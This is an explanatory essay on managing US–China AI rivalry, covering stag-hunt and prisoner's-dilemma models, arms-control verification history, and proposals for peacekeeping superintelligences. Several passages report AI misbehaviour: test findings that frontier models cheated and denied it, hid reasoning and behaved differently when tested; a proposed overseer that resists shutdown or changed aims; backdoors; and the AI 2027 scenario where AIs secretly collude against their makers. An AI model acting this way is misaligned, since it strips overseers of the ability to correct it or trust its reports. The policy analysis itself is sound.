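# Managing AI competition between great powers that do not trust each other: alternatives to a single peacekeeping superintelligence

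## Why rival states find restraint hard to agree on

Great-power competition over artificial intelligence (AI) is mainly between the United States and China. Each government worries about what the other could do with a large lead. Some researchers worry at least as much about the competition itself, which could provoke a war or push developers to build superintelligence (AI far better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks) before anyone knows how to control it. An agreement to hold back might leave both countries better off. One proposal would have a single superintelligent system keep the peace, but rival governments would have to trust that system, and whoever builds it, with nearly everything. Most alternatives are meant to require less trust, but all of them face a problem that arms-control scholars knew long before AI. A state that restrains itself needs to know that its rival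 is doing the same, and the rival may have reasons, including innocent ones, for refusing to let it check.

### What a lead in AI might bring

Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time. A developer first trains such a model, using software that adjusts billions of numbers inside it over weeks or months until it performs well on a vast set of examples and tasks. Running the finished model is called inference, whether it involves answering one person's question or keeping thousands of copies at work on a research problem. Training and inference both require compute, meaning specialised chips and the computing power they supply. People in the field usually measure the size of a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. A hypothetical cluster of 100,000 chips, each doing 10¹⁵ operations a second without a pause, would perform about 8.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP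 in a hundred days.

Compute interests diplomats because so much of AI's progress has come from adding more of it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes a decade in which developers steadily improved their systems by using more data and computing power. It also explains that a lead might grow instead of fading, because if AI can do AI research, a better model helps to build a still better one, and the cycle could speed up into an intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages are arguably visible already in the work that coding agents do inside AI companies.

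The military worry is that superintelligence could undermine nuclear deterrence, which protects a country from conquest by a nuclear power as long as it can credibly threaten to retaliate. Some analysts fear that superintelligence could find an enemy's submarines and mobile launchers, or run a missile defence that nothing gets through. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call the result a decisive military advantage. They point out that the leap in capability would have to be large enough to defeat nuclear deterrence and also sudden, because rivals could match or sabotage a gradual one.

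The political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome, and others think spies would soon erase any lead. But governments act on what they believe a lead would bring. Rendall and colleagues record that in 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, and that President Donald Trump has since declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They see less sign so far that China is bent on racing to superintelligence. Either way, time is short. The policy researcher Miles Brundage notes in Perry World House's essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that the Cold War powers had years to work out deterrence and get used to talking to each other, whereas AI could change the strategic picture within weeks or months.

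### A worked example of limited trust

The following example, with invented numbers, shows why the degree of trust between rivals matters. Two states each choose whether to restrain their AI development or race. The table gives the payoff to the state making the choice.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. Restraint earns 4 if the rival holds back and nothing otherwise, for an average of 4*p*. Racing earns 3 if the rival holds back and 2 if it races, for an average of 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. Restraint is the better bet only if 4*p* > 2 + *p*, or *p* > 2/3. So a government that thinks its rival is 60 per cent likely to hold back will race, even though it would prefer that neither did, and the rival may be reasoning the same way.

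Rival states deciding whether to restrain their AI development face what game theorists call a stag hunt, named after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. It has two stable outcomes, mutual restraint and mutual racing, and which one the states reach depends on how confident each is that the other will hold back.

If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing brings 2 + 3*p*, which is more than the 4*p* from restraint whatever the value of *p*. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which even a state that is certain of its rival's restraint does better by cheating. But suppose the rival has a probability *q* of spotting a breach early enough to start racing too, which cuts the cheat's payoff from 5 to 2. Cheating is then worth 5 − 3*q*, and honest restraint, at 4, is better once *q* exceeds 1/3. If the rival can respond only after the cheat's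 lead has become decisive, *q* is effectively zero.

Katzke and Futerman argue that the United States and China are playing a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They accept two assumptions made by people who want to race, that superintelligence would overpower any army and that governments know it, but argue that these are reasons not to race. A weapon that strong gives rivals cause to attack before it is finished. Losing control of it would be a catastrophe, and even under control it would give its few operators enough power to overthrow their own country's constitution. A state that understood this would rather nobody had superintelligence than have it alone, and would race only for fear that the other side was racing.

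Even in a stag hunt, fear can lead a state to race, as Katzke and Futerman's illustration shows. Suppose the United States sees a 10 per cent chance that its system escapes control and a 20 per cent chance that China builds one if the United States does not. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will build. On this simple comparison, checks that brought the second figure under 10 per cent would reverse the decision. The checks do not have to be perfect, because the greater the advantage of mutual restraint over racing, the less confident a state needs to be that its rival will hold back. In the table above, raising the payoff for mutual restraint from 4 to 10 lowers the required confidence from 2/3 to 2/9.

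Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) are less sure that the stag hunt is the right model. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, their report for the research organisation RAND, shows that the race can be either a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can stand in for human thinking in most economic and military work. In the model, two countries each choose a baseline pace or a faster one that skimps on safety. The first to reach AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either speeds up, both lose *c*, which represents the harm from accidents, misuse and war. If one country stays at the baseline while its rival speeds up, its chance of coming first falls from 0.5 to *x*. Against a rival at the baseline, a country that speeds up therefore gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and loses *c*.

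Put in *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.25, and the gain is 2. If the shared cost is 1, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is 3, they are in a coordination game, the family to which the stag hunt belongs. Racing together remains a stable outcome in both cases, because the model charges *c* in full as soon as one country speeds up, so the other buys no safety by staying slow. (That is a strong assumption. Two reckless projects are presumably more dangerous than one.)

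So the disagreement is mostly about the size of *c* and of *A* − *B*. Nobody can measure either, so governments act on what their leaders believe. A government that regards loss of control as science fiction will see itself as being in a prisoner's dilemma, even if there are good arguments that it should be more afraid. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND study, likewise finds that conditions for cooperation could appear once the model includes existential and systemic risks that build up over time.

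Repetition often makes cooperation possible in a prisoner's dilemma, because a player who cheats in one round can be punished in later ones. It helps less in an AI race. Abraham and colleagues model a race that ends when somebody reaches AGI, and threats of future punishment lose force as that moment approaches. Cooperation lasts most easily when each round is unlikely to be the last and when the slower pace brings large benefits in the meantime.

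### The price of being watched

Both games involve what political scientists call a commitment problem. A state may sincerely promise restraint today but have good reason to break the promise later, and its rival knows this. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why governments do not solve this problem more often. Rivals could in principle negotiate the settlement that their arsenals would have won them and save the money spent on arms. In 2016 the world spent about 2.2 per cent of its output on armed forces. Fear of secret cheating is the obvious obstacle, but a state can remove that fear by allowing inspections, and Coe and Vaynman argue that enough monitoring would make trust unnecessary.

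In one model of arms control, rival states struggle to agree on restraint because inspections reveal too much. One state might arm in secret, and the other might respond by arming in turn or by attacking. Inspections make secret arming riskier, so the first state can credibly promise not to arm. But they also show the inspecting state where bases are weak or stocks are low, and that state cannot credibly promise not to use what it has learned.

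A deal therefore faces a transparency-security trade-off. Each state must give the other enough access that the risk of being caught deters cheating, and that risk must be higher when cheating is quick or the prize is large. But the access must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would gain more by exploiting the information than by keeping the deal. If deterring cheating requires more access than that, no level of inspection can make the deal work.

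Coe and Vaynman show that if states could monitor each other perfectly without endangering their own security, a deal would be possible however strong the temptation to cheat and however slow the victim's response. A state whose rival cheated would be no worse off than without a deal, because it would face the same buildup with the same warning, and both sides would save the cost of the contest for as long as the deal held. For AI, where the temptation to cheat may be enormous, this gives engineers a clear goal of finding checks that reveal compliance and little else.

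Inspections can expose more than a state is willing to reveal. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The sites they most needed to see included presidential palaces and the offices of the security service that kept Saddam alive, and the CIA had already placed people in earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as proof of hidden weapons. Between the world wars, the naval powers limited battleships without inspectors, because a battleship takes years to build and spies can easily see one in the dockyard. The same governments reached no agreement on aircraft, which were built in factories that also served civilians. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have shown how small its stocks were.

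The 1987 treaty that abolished American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles shows that the trade-off between verification and secrecy can be eased. The United States first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then concluded that it could not accept them on its own soil. The final scheme included a sensor at a missile plant that could detect whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. Soviet leaders decided that inspections would embarrass their generals more than they would endanger the country.

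Mikhail Gorbachev had also come to power between the failed talks and the successful ones, so the case does not show how much of the success came from better inspection design. Other scholars blame domestic politics for most failures of arms control. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks can block a treaty only because nobody will tolerate the inspections that would satisfy them, but this explanation seems too simple. In a later book, Vaynman gives domestic change a larger role, arguing that the uncertainty that follows a new leader or social unrest can make agreements possible, some with light monitoring and some with intrusive checks.

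### Silos, fermenters and data centres

The trade-off is much harsher for some technologies than for others. Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, explain the variation with two properties: distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use, and integration, or how widely the technology is used across the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors have to look more closely when military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and each inspection reveals more sensitive information when the technology is widely used.

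In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) borrows a comparison between missile silos and biotechnology. Silos are large, fixed and have no civilian use, and satellites can count them. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the building around it may be full of commercial secrets unrelated to war. Policy can make a technology easier to verify, however. Vaynman and Volpe, in their chapter for Perry World House, recall that in the 1960s the superpowers deployed military missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s the two were easier to tell apart, because the armed forces had moved their missiles into hardened silos while the space agencies kept launching from above ground.

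Daley places the data centres that train frontier AI between the two cases, because they resemble the silo from outside but are closer to the fermenter inside. They hold thousands of advanced chips in one place, need heavy power lines and cooling equipment, and depend on a supply chain that few companies control. Yet one cluster may serve a chatbot, a research project, an intelligence agency and an army. An inspector trying to determine the size of a training run might also learn how fast a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and how a leading laboratory organises its work.

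Brundage, also writing for Perry World House, adds that knowing where the chips are would not be enough. One country can operate a data centre in another, which hides who controls it. Outsiders cannot easily tell what the chips are doing, and better algorithms get more out of the same hardware.

Vaynman and Volpe put AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where nobody can verify an agreement without exposing military or economic secrets. They reject the popular idea of an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency. That agency's inspectors could visit nuclear power plants without learning much about a country's conventional forces. Hatz's review of 43 works, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), reports the same objection from many critics: nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware, while AI has uses across the whole economy.

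Katzke and Futerman accept that conclusion for AI in general but reject it for superintelligence. They argue that building superintelligence would require the very largest data centres, and that the economy would not yet depend on a system that did not exist. States could also keep training clusters apart from the computers that run military AI, so that inspectors of one would learn little about the other.

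The narrower target looks more promising, but the argument assumes that superintelligence projects stand out from ordinary ones, and companies also train their commercial models in very large data centres. Katzke and Futerman concede that training spread over many sites, or algorithms that need much less compute, would weaken their case. Daley points out that developers can also now add abilities at the inference stage, by letting a finished model compute for longer, which leaves no new training run to detect. Large training runs are still the most visible thing to regulate, but no one has yet shown that a rival could confirm what is happening in a data centre without learning too much else.

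### Three inspections or seven

Even good monitoring instruments leave some doubt, and governments have to decide how much to accept. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted the right to inspect suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the Americans asked for seven. According to Daley, both figures were political rather than seismological judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept and how much spying it would tolerate in return. The two sides also disagreed over inspection procedures and treaty language, and the talks on a full ban failed. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive checks.

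Technical facts limited the argument but could not settle how much risk of cheating to accept. A country could muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off inside a large enough underground cavity. Opponents of a ban assumed that this would be easy and treated the mere possibility as reason enough to reject one. Supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity unnoticed and what a cheat would lose if caught.

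Daley expects the same quarrel over any limit on AI training. Negotiators would have to agree on the smallest undeclared training run that inspectors must be able to catch, how reliably and how soon they must catch it, and how to count a run split between several sites. Some objections will expose real defects, but others will come from people who want no agreement and who can present every imaginable evasion as proof that verification is hopeless. Those who demand more certainty will then demand more access, reviving the fear of espionage that led governments to restrict access. A government that expects to win may also refuse monitoring at any level of precision, because early warning mostly helps the side that is behind.

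## A single AI that keeps the peace, and the trust it requires

Neither the United States nor China wants the other's inspectors in its data centres. A single overseer, a superintelligent system with the authority and means to keep peace among all states, could monitor both instead. It would intervene only when someone prepared for war or tried to build a rival to it. If it kept what it saw to itself, no government would learn another's secrets, and the trade-off between transparency and security would largely disappear, but every government would have to trust the overseer.

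### From singleton to night watchman

The broader idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who used the word "singleton" in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) for a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. That agency can defeat any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its domain, including taxes and territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a friendly superintelligent machine. The machine might enforce only a few background conditions, such as security, and be almost invisible in daily life.

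A singleton is attractive because it could end arms races and other contests that independent states may be unable to stop by themselves. A state would no longer have to guess whether its rival was holding back. But Bostrom pointed out that a world of many states can limit the damage when one goes bad, because its neighbours can overtake it, invade it, take in its emigrants or show its people a better way to live. A bad singleton would have no neighbours to do this, and good enough surveillance might make it permanent.

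Bostrom also warned that trying to create a singleton by force would be risky while other powers could still resist. In *The Singleton Paradox*, published by Marine Corps University Press, Zweibelson (2023) writes that an AI singleton might free the world from war, or might start a catastrophic war between those who have it and those still trying to build their own.

The fullest recent proposal for a peacekeeping artificial superintelligence (ASI) is *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, an essay that an AI alignment researcher posted online in 2025 after visiting the research organisation Forethought. Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple had been thinking about a very similar idea, with essentially the same name, in 2022. The name comes from the night-watchman state, which the philosopher Robert Nozick popularised. Such a state is a minimal government that protects people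 from violence and theft, and stops anyone else from becoming strong enough to prevent it from doing so. The essay gives a superintelligence the same duties between countries.

It assumes a scenario in which the United States and China are racing and war is possible, though perhaps not likely. Within a year or two, AI will go from assisting human decision-makers to surpassing them. Researchers have more or less solved alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. A leading state or a coalition then builds the overseer, perhaps as the centrepiece of a treaty between the two powers.

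The overseer's main duty would be to prevent invasions and mass catastrophes, such as a genocide or the release of an engineered virus. It would leave individual murders and ordinary disputes to national authorities. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the overseer would warn the Russian government that the attack would fail, and if Russia went ahead anyway, it would destroy the weapons without hurting anyone. This would require a lot of surveillance, though the essay asks that it intrude as little as possible. The essay suggests that invasions would be easy to spot and, more tentatively, that bioterrorism would be harder but manageable.

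Other superintelligences would be the greatest threat to an AI overseer. It would therefore either stop any training run that might produce one, or audit the new AI, perhaps supervising its training closely, to make sure it would not do anything the overseer would prevent. Because the overseer would keep improving itself, it could let everyone else's AI improve too, but it would not let anyone catch up.

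The overseer would also block attempts to shut it down or change its aims, except through a procedure fixed before its creation. Changing its duties or retiring it would require a consensus among the world's major powers. The rule would not name the United States or China, because those two countries may not matter much in a hundred years. If the rules were ambiguous, a panel of humans, AI systems or both could interpret them, as a court does. Alternatively, the overseer could simulate what a specified panel would agree on.

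Besides preventing war, the overseer would prevent extortion in negotiations, hold back early claims to outer space and stop any regime from using AI to entrench itself permanently. The essay defends the rule on space with an imaginary treaty of 1700 in which England gives the other major powers parts of Canada in exchange for the whole Milky Way outside the Earth. Nobody today would feel bound by it, because the signatories had no idea what they were trading. That may be right, but each extra duty gives some government another reason to reject the overseer. Deciding whether a regime has entrenched itself means judging a country's internal politics, and an authoritarian government might well suspect that the rule was aimed at it.

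### What has to be true before anyone switches it on

The plan assumes that alignment has been solved, but nobody has solved it yet. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before their release, wrote in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), "Alignment is not solved".

Even if it were, the major powers would still have to agree on a written specification of what the overseer may and must do. The essay is optimistic about this and cites the American Constitution. The states disagreed about the slave trade and how to divide seats in the legislature, but they compromised because a wide range of deals was better for all of them than no union. This precedent is less reassuring than it looks, because the compromise on slavery postponed that dispute, and the states went to war over it in 1861. A specification for a superintelligence would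 also postpone some disputes, and the parties could not reopen them by force.

Next, each power would have to confirm that the builders trained the system on the agreed text and added no backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only when somebody supplies a secret trigger. A missile treaty can work with imperfect checks, because a state that catches its rival cheating can still rearm. The checks on the overseer have to succeed the first time, because it is designed to resist later interference. A government that discovered a backdoor a year after the launch would have to rely for help on a machine that its rival controlled.

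The essay calls it "not crazy" to hope for something about half as good as perfect openness, in which the powers mostly trust the process. Whether that would be enough depends on how much they fear the alternative.

Finally, someone has to give the overseer the means to act. The founding powers might lend it forces at the start, and it might later earn its own resources in the world economy. But America would be unable to restrain an overseer strong enough to stop an American invasion. The essay suggests that if governments refused to grant that much power, the system could rely on diplomacy. However skilled a mediator it was, it could not then protect a state whose rival ignored it.

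All four conditions have to hold at once, so a government needs high confidence in each to have even moderate confidence in the whole scheme. If it is 80 per cent confident of each, and we assume for simplicity that the conditions are independent, its confidence in the scheme is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. To be two-thirds confident in the scheme, it would need to be about 90 per cent confident of each condition.

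### Evidence on checking a model's goals

Verification is the only one of the four conditions with a body of experimental research. Developers do not program a model's goals line by line, and no one can yet read them directly from the numbers that training produces, so researchers have to infer them from indirect evidence.

*Loss of Oversight*, a report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues that AISI published in May 2026, examines five sources of such evidence: how a model behaves, the reasoning it writes out while working, the activity inside its network, the design of its memory, and training meant to make it honest. The team also interviewed 25 experts from AI developers, government, academia and non-governmental organisations. They concluded that the foundations of today's oversight are likely to erode unless somebody intervenes. Taylor, giving a personal view, described present oversight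 as pretty decent, "not great, not terrible".

Behaviour is the most obvious evidence but also the easiest to fake. A model that recognises a test can behave well until the test ends, and a backdoored model would behave well in every test that lacked the trigger. Asking the model does not help much either. In July 2026 AISI reported on five frontier models it had tested for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

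Written reasoning has been more revealing. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, cites earlier work in which a model's reasoning helped show whether it had detected that it was being tested, whether it acted differently as a result, and whether it had harmful aims that tests had not yet uncovered. An inspector looking for a hidden loyalty would want this kind of evidence.

Monitoring is becoming less dependable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., December 2026) used AISI's pre-release tests of frontier models to track the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving model. Many of those properties are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. One reason is that models need to write down less of their reasoning. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a test in which a recent model, showing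 no working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model had solved problems that would take about six minutes. Recent models are also better at keeping specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The December report has no figures on how often they do it without instructions.

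These tests did not examine an overseer, which could be harder to check in some ways and easier in others. AISI was looking for misbehaviour that developers also want to find, whereas a government checking a rival's superintelligence would have to consider that the builder had hidden something on purpose, in a system more capable than any AISI has examined. But the founding powers could watch the training from the first day, and might learn more that way than by questioning a finished model. For now, no government could honestly claim to know what such a system would do.

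Some supporters of the idea set the same condition. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) extends the plan to space, with an overseer aboard every vessel that leaves to settle another star. Its writers expect that provably secure AI systems with a precisely defined remit will eventually be possible, but they would probably oppose their own proposal without strong guarantees that the overseer would enforce only its narrow code. They also note that if all the overseers are identical, one bug endangers every colony, but each additional design is another chance for one to be faulty.

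### Taiwan, permanence and the last resort

Taiwan is the hardest political problem. The night-watchman essay accepts that China might join only if the specification exempted an invasion of the island, and calls such an exemption sad but perhaps necessary. The exemption would leave open what may be the most likely route to war between the United States and China, and so remove much of the reason for having an overseer. Covering Taiwan would be no simpler. One reader asked what the system would do if Beijing sent police officers instead of soldiers to make arrests there, or if a state committed genocide against a regional minority that then tried to secede. The essay answers that explicit compromises can settle the foreseeable cases and the panel can settle the rest. The choice of who sits on the panel then becomes one of the most valuable prizes in world politics, but the essay says only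 that reasonable compromises could be found.

Other readers objected to the whole arrangement. They argued that a body with a monopoly on force, control over AI training and enough surveillance to prevent its own overthrow is alarmingly close to a world dictatorship, and that handing power to it would itself be a permanent loss of human control. The essay's reply is that the overseer would only keep the peace. People would decide later, in greater safety and with better advisers, how to divide the universe and whether there should be a world government.

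This reply depends heavily on the procedure for retiring the overseer. If retirement requires a consensus of the major powers, any one of them can keep the overseer running, and a state that benefited from the original settlement would have strong reason to do so. A looser rule would make the overseer easier to remove but also easier for an ambitious coalition to capture. Forethought concedes that its own version is a lock-in event.

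A subtler problem is that banning war changes how states bargain. States negotiate today knowing they could go to war as a last resort if talks fail, and this affects the terms they accept even when nobody threatens anything. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two countries, a holder and a challenger, dispute a province worth 10 to each. The challenger would win a war 70 per cent of the time, and each side would suffer losses worth 2. Fighting is then worth 7 − 2 = 5 to the challenger and 3 − 2 = 1 to the holder, so both prefer any peaceful deal that gives the challenger between 5 and 9. If an overseer bans war, the holder can refuse every offer and keep all 10.

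Banning war therefore shifts bargaining power from the militarily strong to whoever already holds what is in dispute. Many people would call that progress, but the plan needs the strong states' consent. The reader who raised this problem suggested that existing property rights could serve as the fallback on Earth, but there are no existing holdings in space. The founders might have to settle in advance the questions that the plan was supposed to leave for later. The essay rules out extortion and premature claims to space, but its author admits to having no worked-out account of how space would eventually open up.

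### The Baruch Plan of 1946

Governments have once before discussed giving a single authority control of a technology that frightened them. In early 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, the US Under Secretary of State, asked for a plan to control atomic energy from a group of consultants whose leading physicist was J. Robert Oppenheimer. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority with a worldwide monopoly in most of the important areas of the field.

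*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) explains that the consultants chose ownership because they did not believe inspections would be enough. The authority would run the mines, refineries and plants that produced material for bombs. Countries would keep only the activities the consultants thought harmless, and would need a licence for them. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that no single state would hold them all if the scheme collapsed.

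The financier Bernard Baruch presented a harder version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. Under his plan, violators would face swift and certain punishment, possibly including atomic attack, and no member of the Security Council could veto it. Time's *International Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates privately called this clause "unrealistic". The plan also began with a survey of Soviet resources, so the Soviet Union would have had to reveal secrets at once, while the United States would have given up little in the early stages and could still have walked away. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto".

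Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, countered with a treaty that would ban atomic weapons and require countries to destroy existing ones, which only the United States had, within three months of its taking effect. Each state would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay. On 30 December the UN's atomic energy commission adopted its report, which included Baruch's proposals, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, so it went no further. The first Soviet bomb exploded in August 1949.

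Zaidi and Dafoe think the failure had more than enough causes. The two governments had conflicting interests around the world and had trusted each other less and less since early 1945. By the middle of 1946 both were negotiating largely for propaganda. The historian David Holloway, writing about Stalin's papers in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, notes that in August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. In November 1946 Stalin did approve a proposal for permanent international inspection bodies, but they would have operated within the Security Council system. Forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew President Truman would not give up America's.

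So better drafting would probably not have saved the plan. The quarrel over the veto may have mattered little, because the only real sanction against a great power was war, whatever the voting rules. A superintelligent overseer would fix that weakness, since it could act without asking its members to fight, but it would worsen the problem of who goes first. In 1946 the Soviet Union would have had to accept an American monopoly during the transition. With an overseer, somebody would have to build the most powerful system in the world, and everyone else would have to let them finish it.

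One case cannot prove much, and AI differs from nuclear technology in two ways that make a single authority harder to arrange. Zaidi and Dafoe note that states controlled early nuclear technology, whereas private companies lead in AI. Nuclear weapons also stop adding much security once a country can reliably retaliate, and nobody has identified a similar plateau for AI. Still, frightened governments will consider plans they would normally dismiss. The people who drew up the 1946 plan sincerely thought it could work, and a version of it became official American policy within months.

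### Five functions in one machine

The Atomic Development Authority would have owned dangerous nuclear facilities and monitored for violations, which the Security Council would have punished. A single AI overseer would combine these roles with others. It would have five functions, and each would require the participating states to trust something different.

| Function | What happens under a single overseer | What each state has to trust |
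|---|---|---|
| Setting rules | The major powers write a specification, and builders train the system to follow it | The text has no gap that favours a rival |
| Watching | The overseer monitors armies, laboratories and data centres | It passes no secrets to anyone |
| Judging | The overseer decides what counts as a breach, perhaps with a panel's guidance | It reads the rules the same way for everybody |
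| Enforcing | The overseer disarms violators and stops rival superintelligences | Nobody can turn its force to their own ends |
| Amending | The major powers change or retire it by consensus | It will obey them, and no power will block a needed change |

A single system that performs all five functions could detect an attack, judge it and stop it in moments, while governments would still be arguing over the evidence. But one hidden flaw could corrupt all five functions, because the system that misreads a breach also punishes it and protects itself from correction. The night-watchman essay mentions variants that divide the work among several systems or give each power its own. States can also separate the functions entirely and assign some to people or simpler machines. A sensor that counts chips needs no authority to use force, and a state that dislikes its readings can still argue about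 the response.

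## Dividing or sharing control of the most capable AI

Governments that would refuse to give one AI the powers of rule-making, surveillance, judgement and force might still agree to split those powers between several AIs, or to own one AI jointly. They would still have AI strong enough to stop a war or a dangerous training run, which is the main attraction of a single overseer, and each government would have some control over it. Whether this lowers the trust required depends mostly on what happens when the governments disagree.

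### Two overseers in the Taiwan Strait

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* suggests that if the United States and China cannot build one system that both trust, each could build its own. The Chinese system might oversee the United States and its allies, while the American system oversaw everyone else, including China. Neither government would depend on a shared system that might contain its rival's backdoor. But each would have to let its rival's system monitor its army and laboratories, and few people in Beijing would expect an American system to keep the information it collected confidential.

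The essay mentions that the two systems might clash over Taiwan but doesn't resolve the case. Suppose Chinese landing ships begin loading troops at ports opposite the island. The American overseer, which watches China, classifies this as preparation for an invasion, warns Beijing and gets ready to disable the ships. The Chinese overseer, whose specification treats Taiwan as part of China, classifies the loading as a domestic matter and the American move as a foreign attack that it has a duty to stop. Each system has applied its specification correctly, and the outcome depends on a rule that the founders would have had to write years earlier.

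| Rule for disagreements | Result | Who has decided |
|---|---|---|
| Both overseers must approve any use of force | Neither intervenes and the invasion goes ahead | The government that moved first |
| Either overseer may act alone | One backs down, or the two fight | The stronger system |
| A third body breaks the tie | Both obey its ruling, if it rules in time | Whoever appointed that body |
| The question goes back to the governments | Washington and Beijing bargain as they would today, with less time | The two governments |

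Requiring both systems to approve action would leave Taiwan to defend itself in this case, though the rule may seem cautious. Letting either system act alone could start the war that both exist to prevent. A tie-breaking body would bring back the dispute over who sits on a single overseer's panel.

For ambiguous cases, the essay suggests telling the system to work out a fair bargain between the world powers, in proportion to their power. But rivals on the brink of war often disagree about the balance of power, and two overseers might likewise estimate it differently around Taiwan. One reader also pointed out that powerful parties have rarely deferred to impartial human judges, even though such judges were available.

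Two overseers with identical specifications would seldom conflict. But the United States and China would first have to agree on what those specifications say about issues such as Taiwan, and that disagreement is also one of the hardest obstacles to sharing a single overseer. Having two systems therefore protects each state against a rigged one but does little to settle disputes over the rules. It would work best where both governments already want the same thing, such as keeping engineered viruses away from terrorists.

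The two systems would also have to stay about equally strong. The night-watchman plan relies on an overseer that keeps improving itself, and if there were two, small differences in their rates of improvement would compound. If they started equal and one became 10 per cent more capable each month and the other 12 per cent, the faster one would be about 1.5 times as capable as the slower after two years. The government with the slower system would foresee this and might act before it fell too far behind.

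### One overseer in several parts

A jointly built overseer could instead split its work among several systems. In one of the essay's variants, one system decides what to do, another checks that the action is within the overseer's remit, and a third carries it out. As a made-up example, suppose the deciding system wrongly orders force in one case out of 100 and the checking system misses one in ten of those errors. If the two systems' errors are independent, wrongful force occurs in one case out of 1,000. But if the same developer trained both in the same way, the checker may share the decider's blind spots and catch almost none of its errors.

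Having different countries build the parts would make shared flaws less likely. But if China built the checker and the United States built the decider, China's system could veto every intervention, which would recreate the Taiwan deadlock inside a single overseer. Even an unbiased checker could block justified interventions by mistake, and if it blocked 5 per cent of them, one invasion in twenty would go unanswered.

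The essay also considers dividing the work by threat, with one system guarding against biological attack, another preventing the use of unsafe AI, and another negotiating between countries. This would reduce surveillance, since a system that looks for engineered viruses does not need to follow troop movements. But it would not spread power very evenly, because the system responsible for unsafe AI has to be able to defeat any AI anyone builds. States would therefore have to trust that system nearly as much as they would trust a single overseer.

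A system that only mediated would need much less trust. In the Taiwan crisis it could carry offers between the capitals, but Beijing would be free to reject them all.

### An overseer that rival AIs design

The most detailed account of a jointly designed overseer is a fictional scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland's *AI 2027*, in which an American AI company races a Chinese one. The scenario has two endings. In both, each country has a superintelligence by the end of the decade, and the two AIs propose a peace treaty and a new system, Consensus-1, to enforce it. In the more hopeful ending, Consensus-1 upholds the treaty even if someone later orders it to do otherwise or tries to retrain it. The AIs also design chips that can run only Consensus-1, and both countries replace their old chips with the new ones.

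Replacing the chips gradually is meant to make goodwill unnecessary. Suppose each country has replaced 30 per cent of its chips when one government decides to break the treaty. That government would have to fight the 30 per cent of its own machines that now enforced the treaty, as well as its rival's whole infrastructure. Kokotajlo and Lifland add that the parties could replace the most important chips first, so that a cheater would have a lot to lose from an early stage. A government might still hide a data centre full of old chips, but the country's new machines would be required to search for it.

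Human inspectors could count the chips, look for signs of tampering and check that neither country was falling behind. In principle, they could also confirm that both countries were running the same software, but they could not tell what it would eventually do.

The two endings show how much that matters. In the hopeful one, the Chinese AI secretly tells its American counterpart that it does not care about China and offers to betray the country in return for resources in space. The public treaty is a decoy, and Consensus-1 will also enforce the secret deal. In the other ending, neither AI shares its makers' aims, Consensus-1 inherits the goals of both, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone. Inspectors would have recorded much the same thing in both endings, as old chips left the data centres and new ones arrived.

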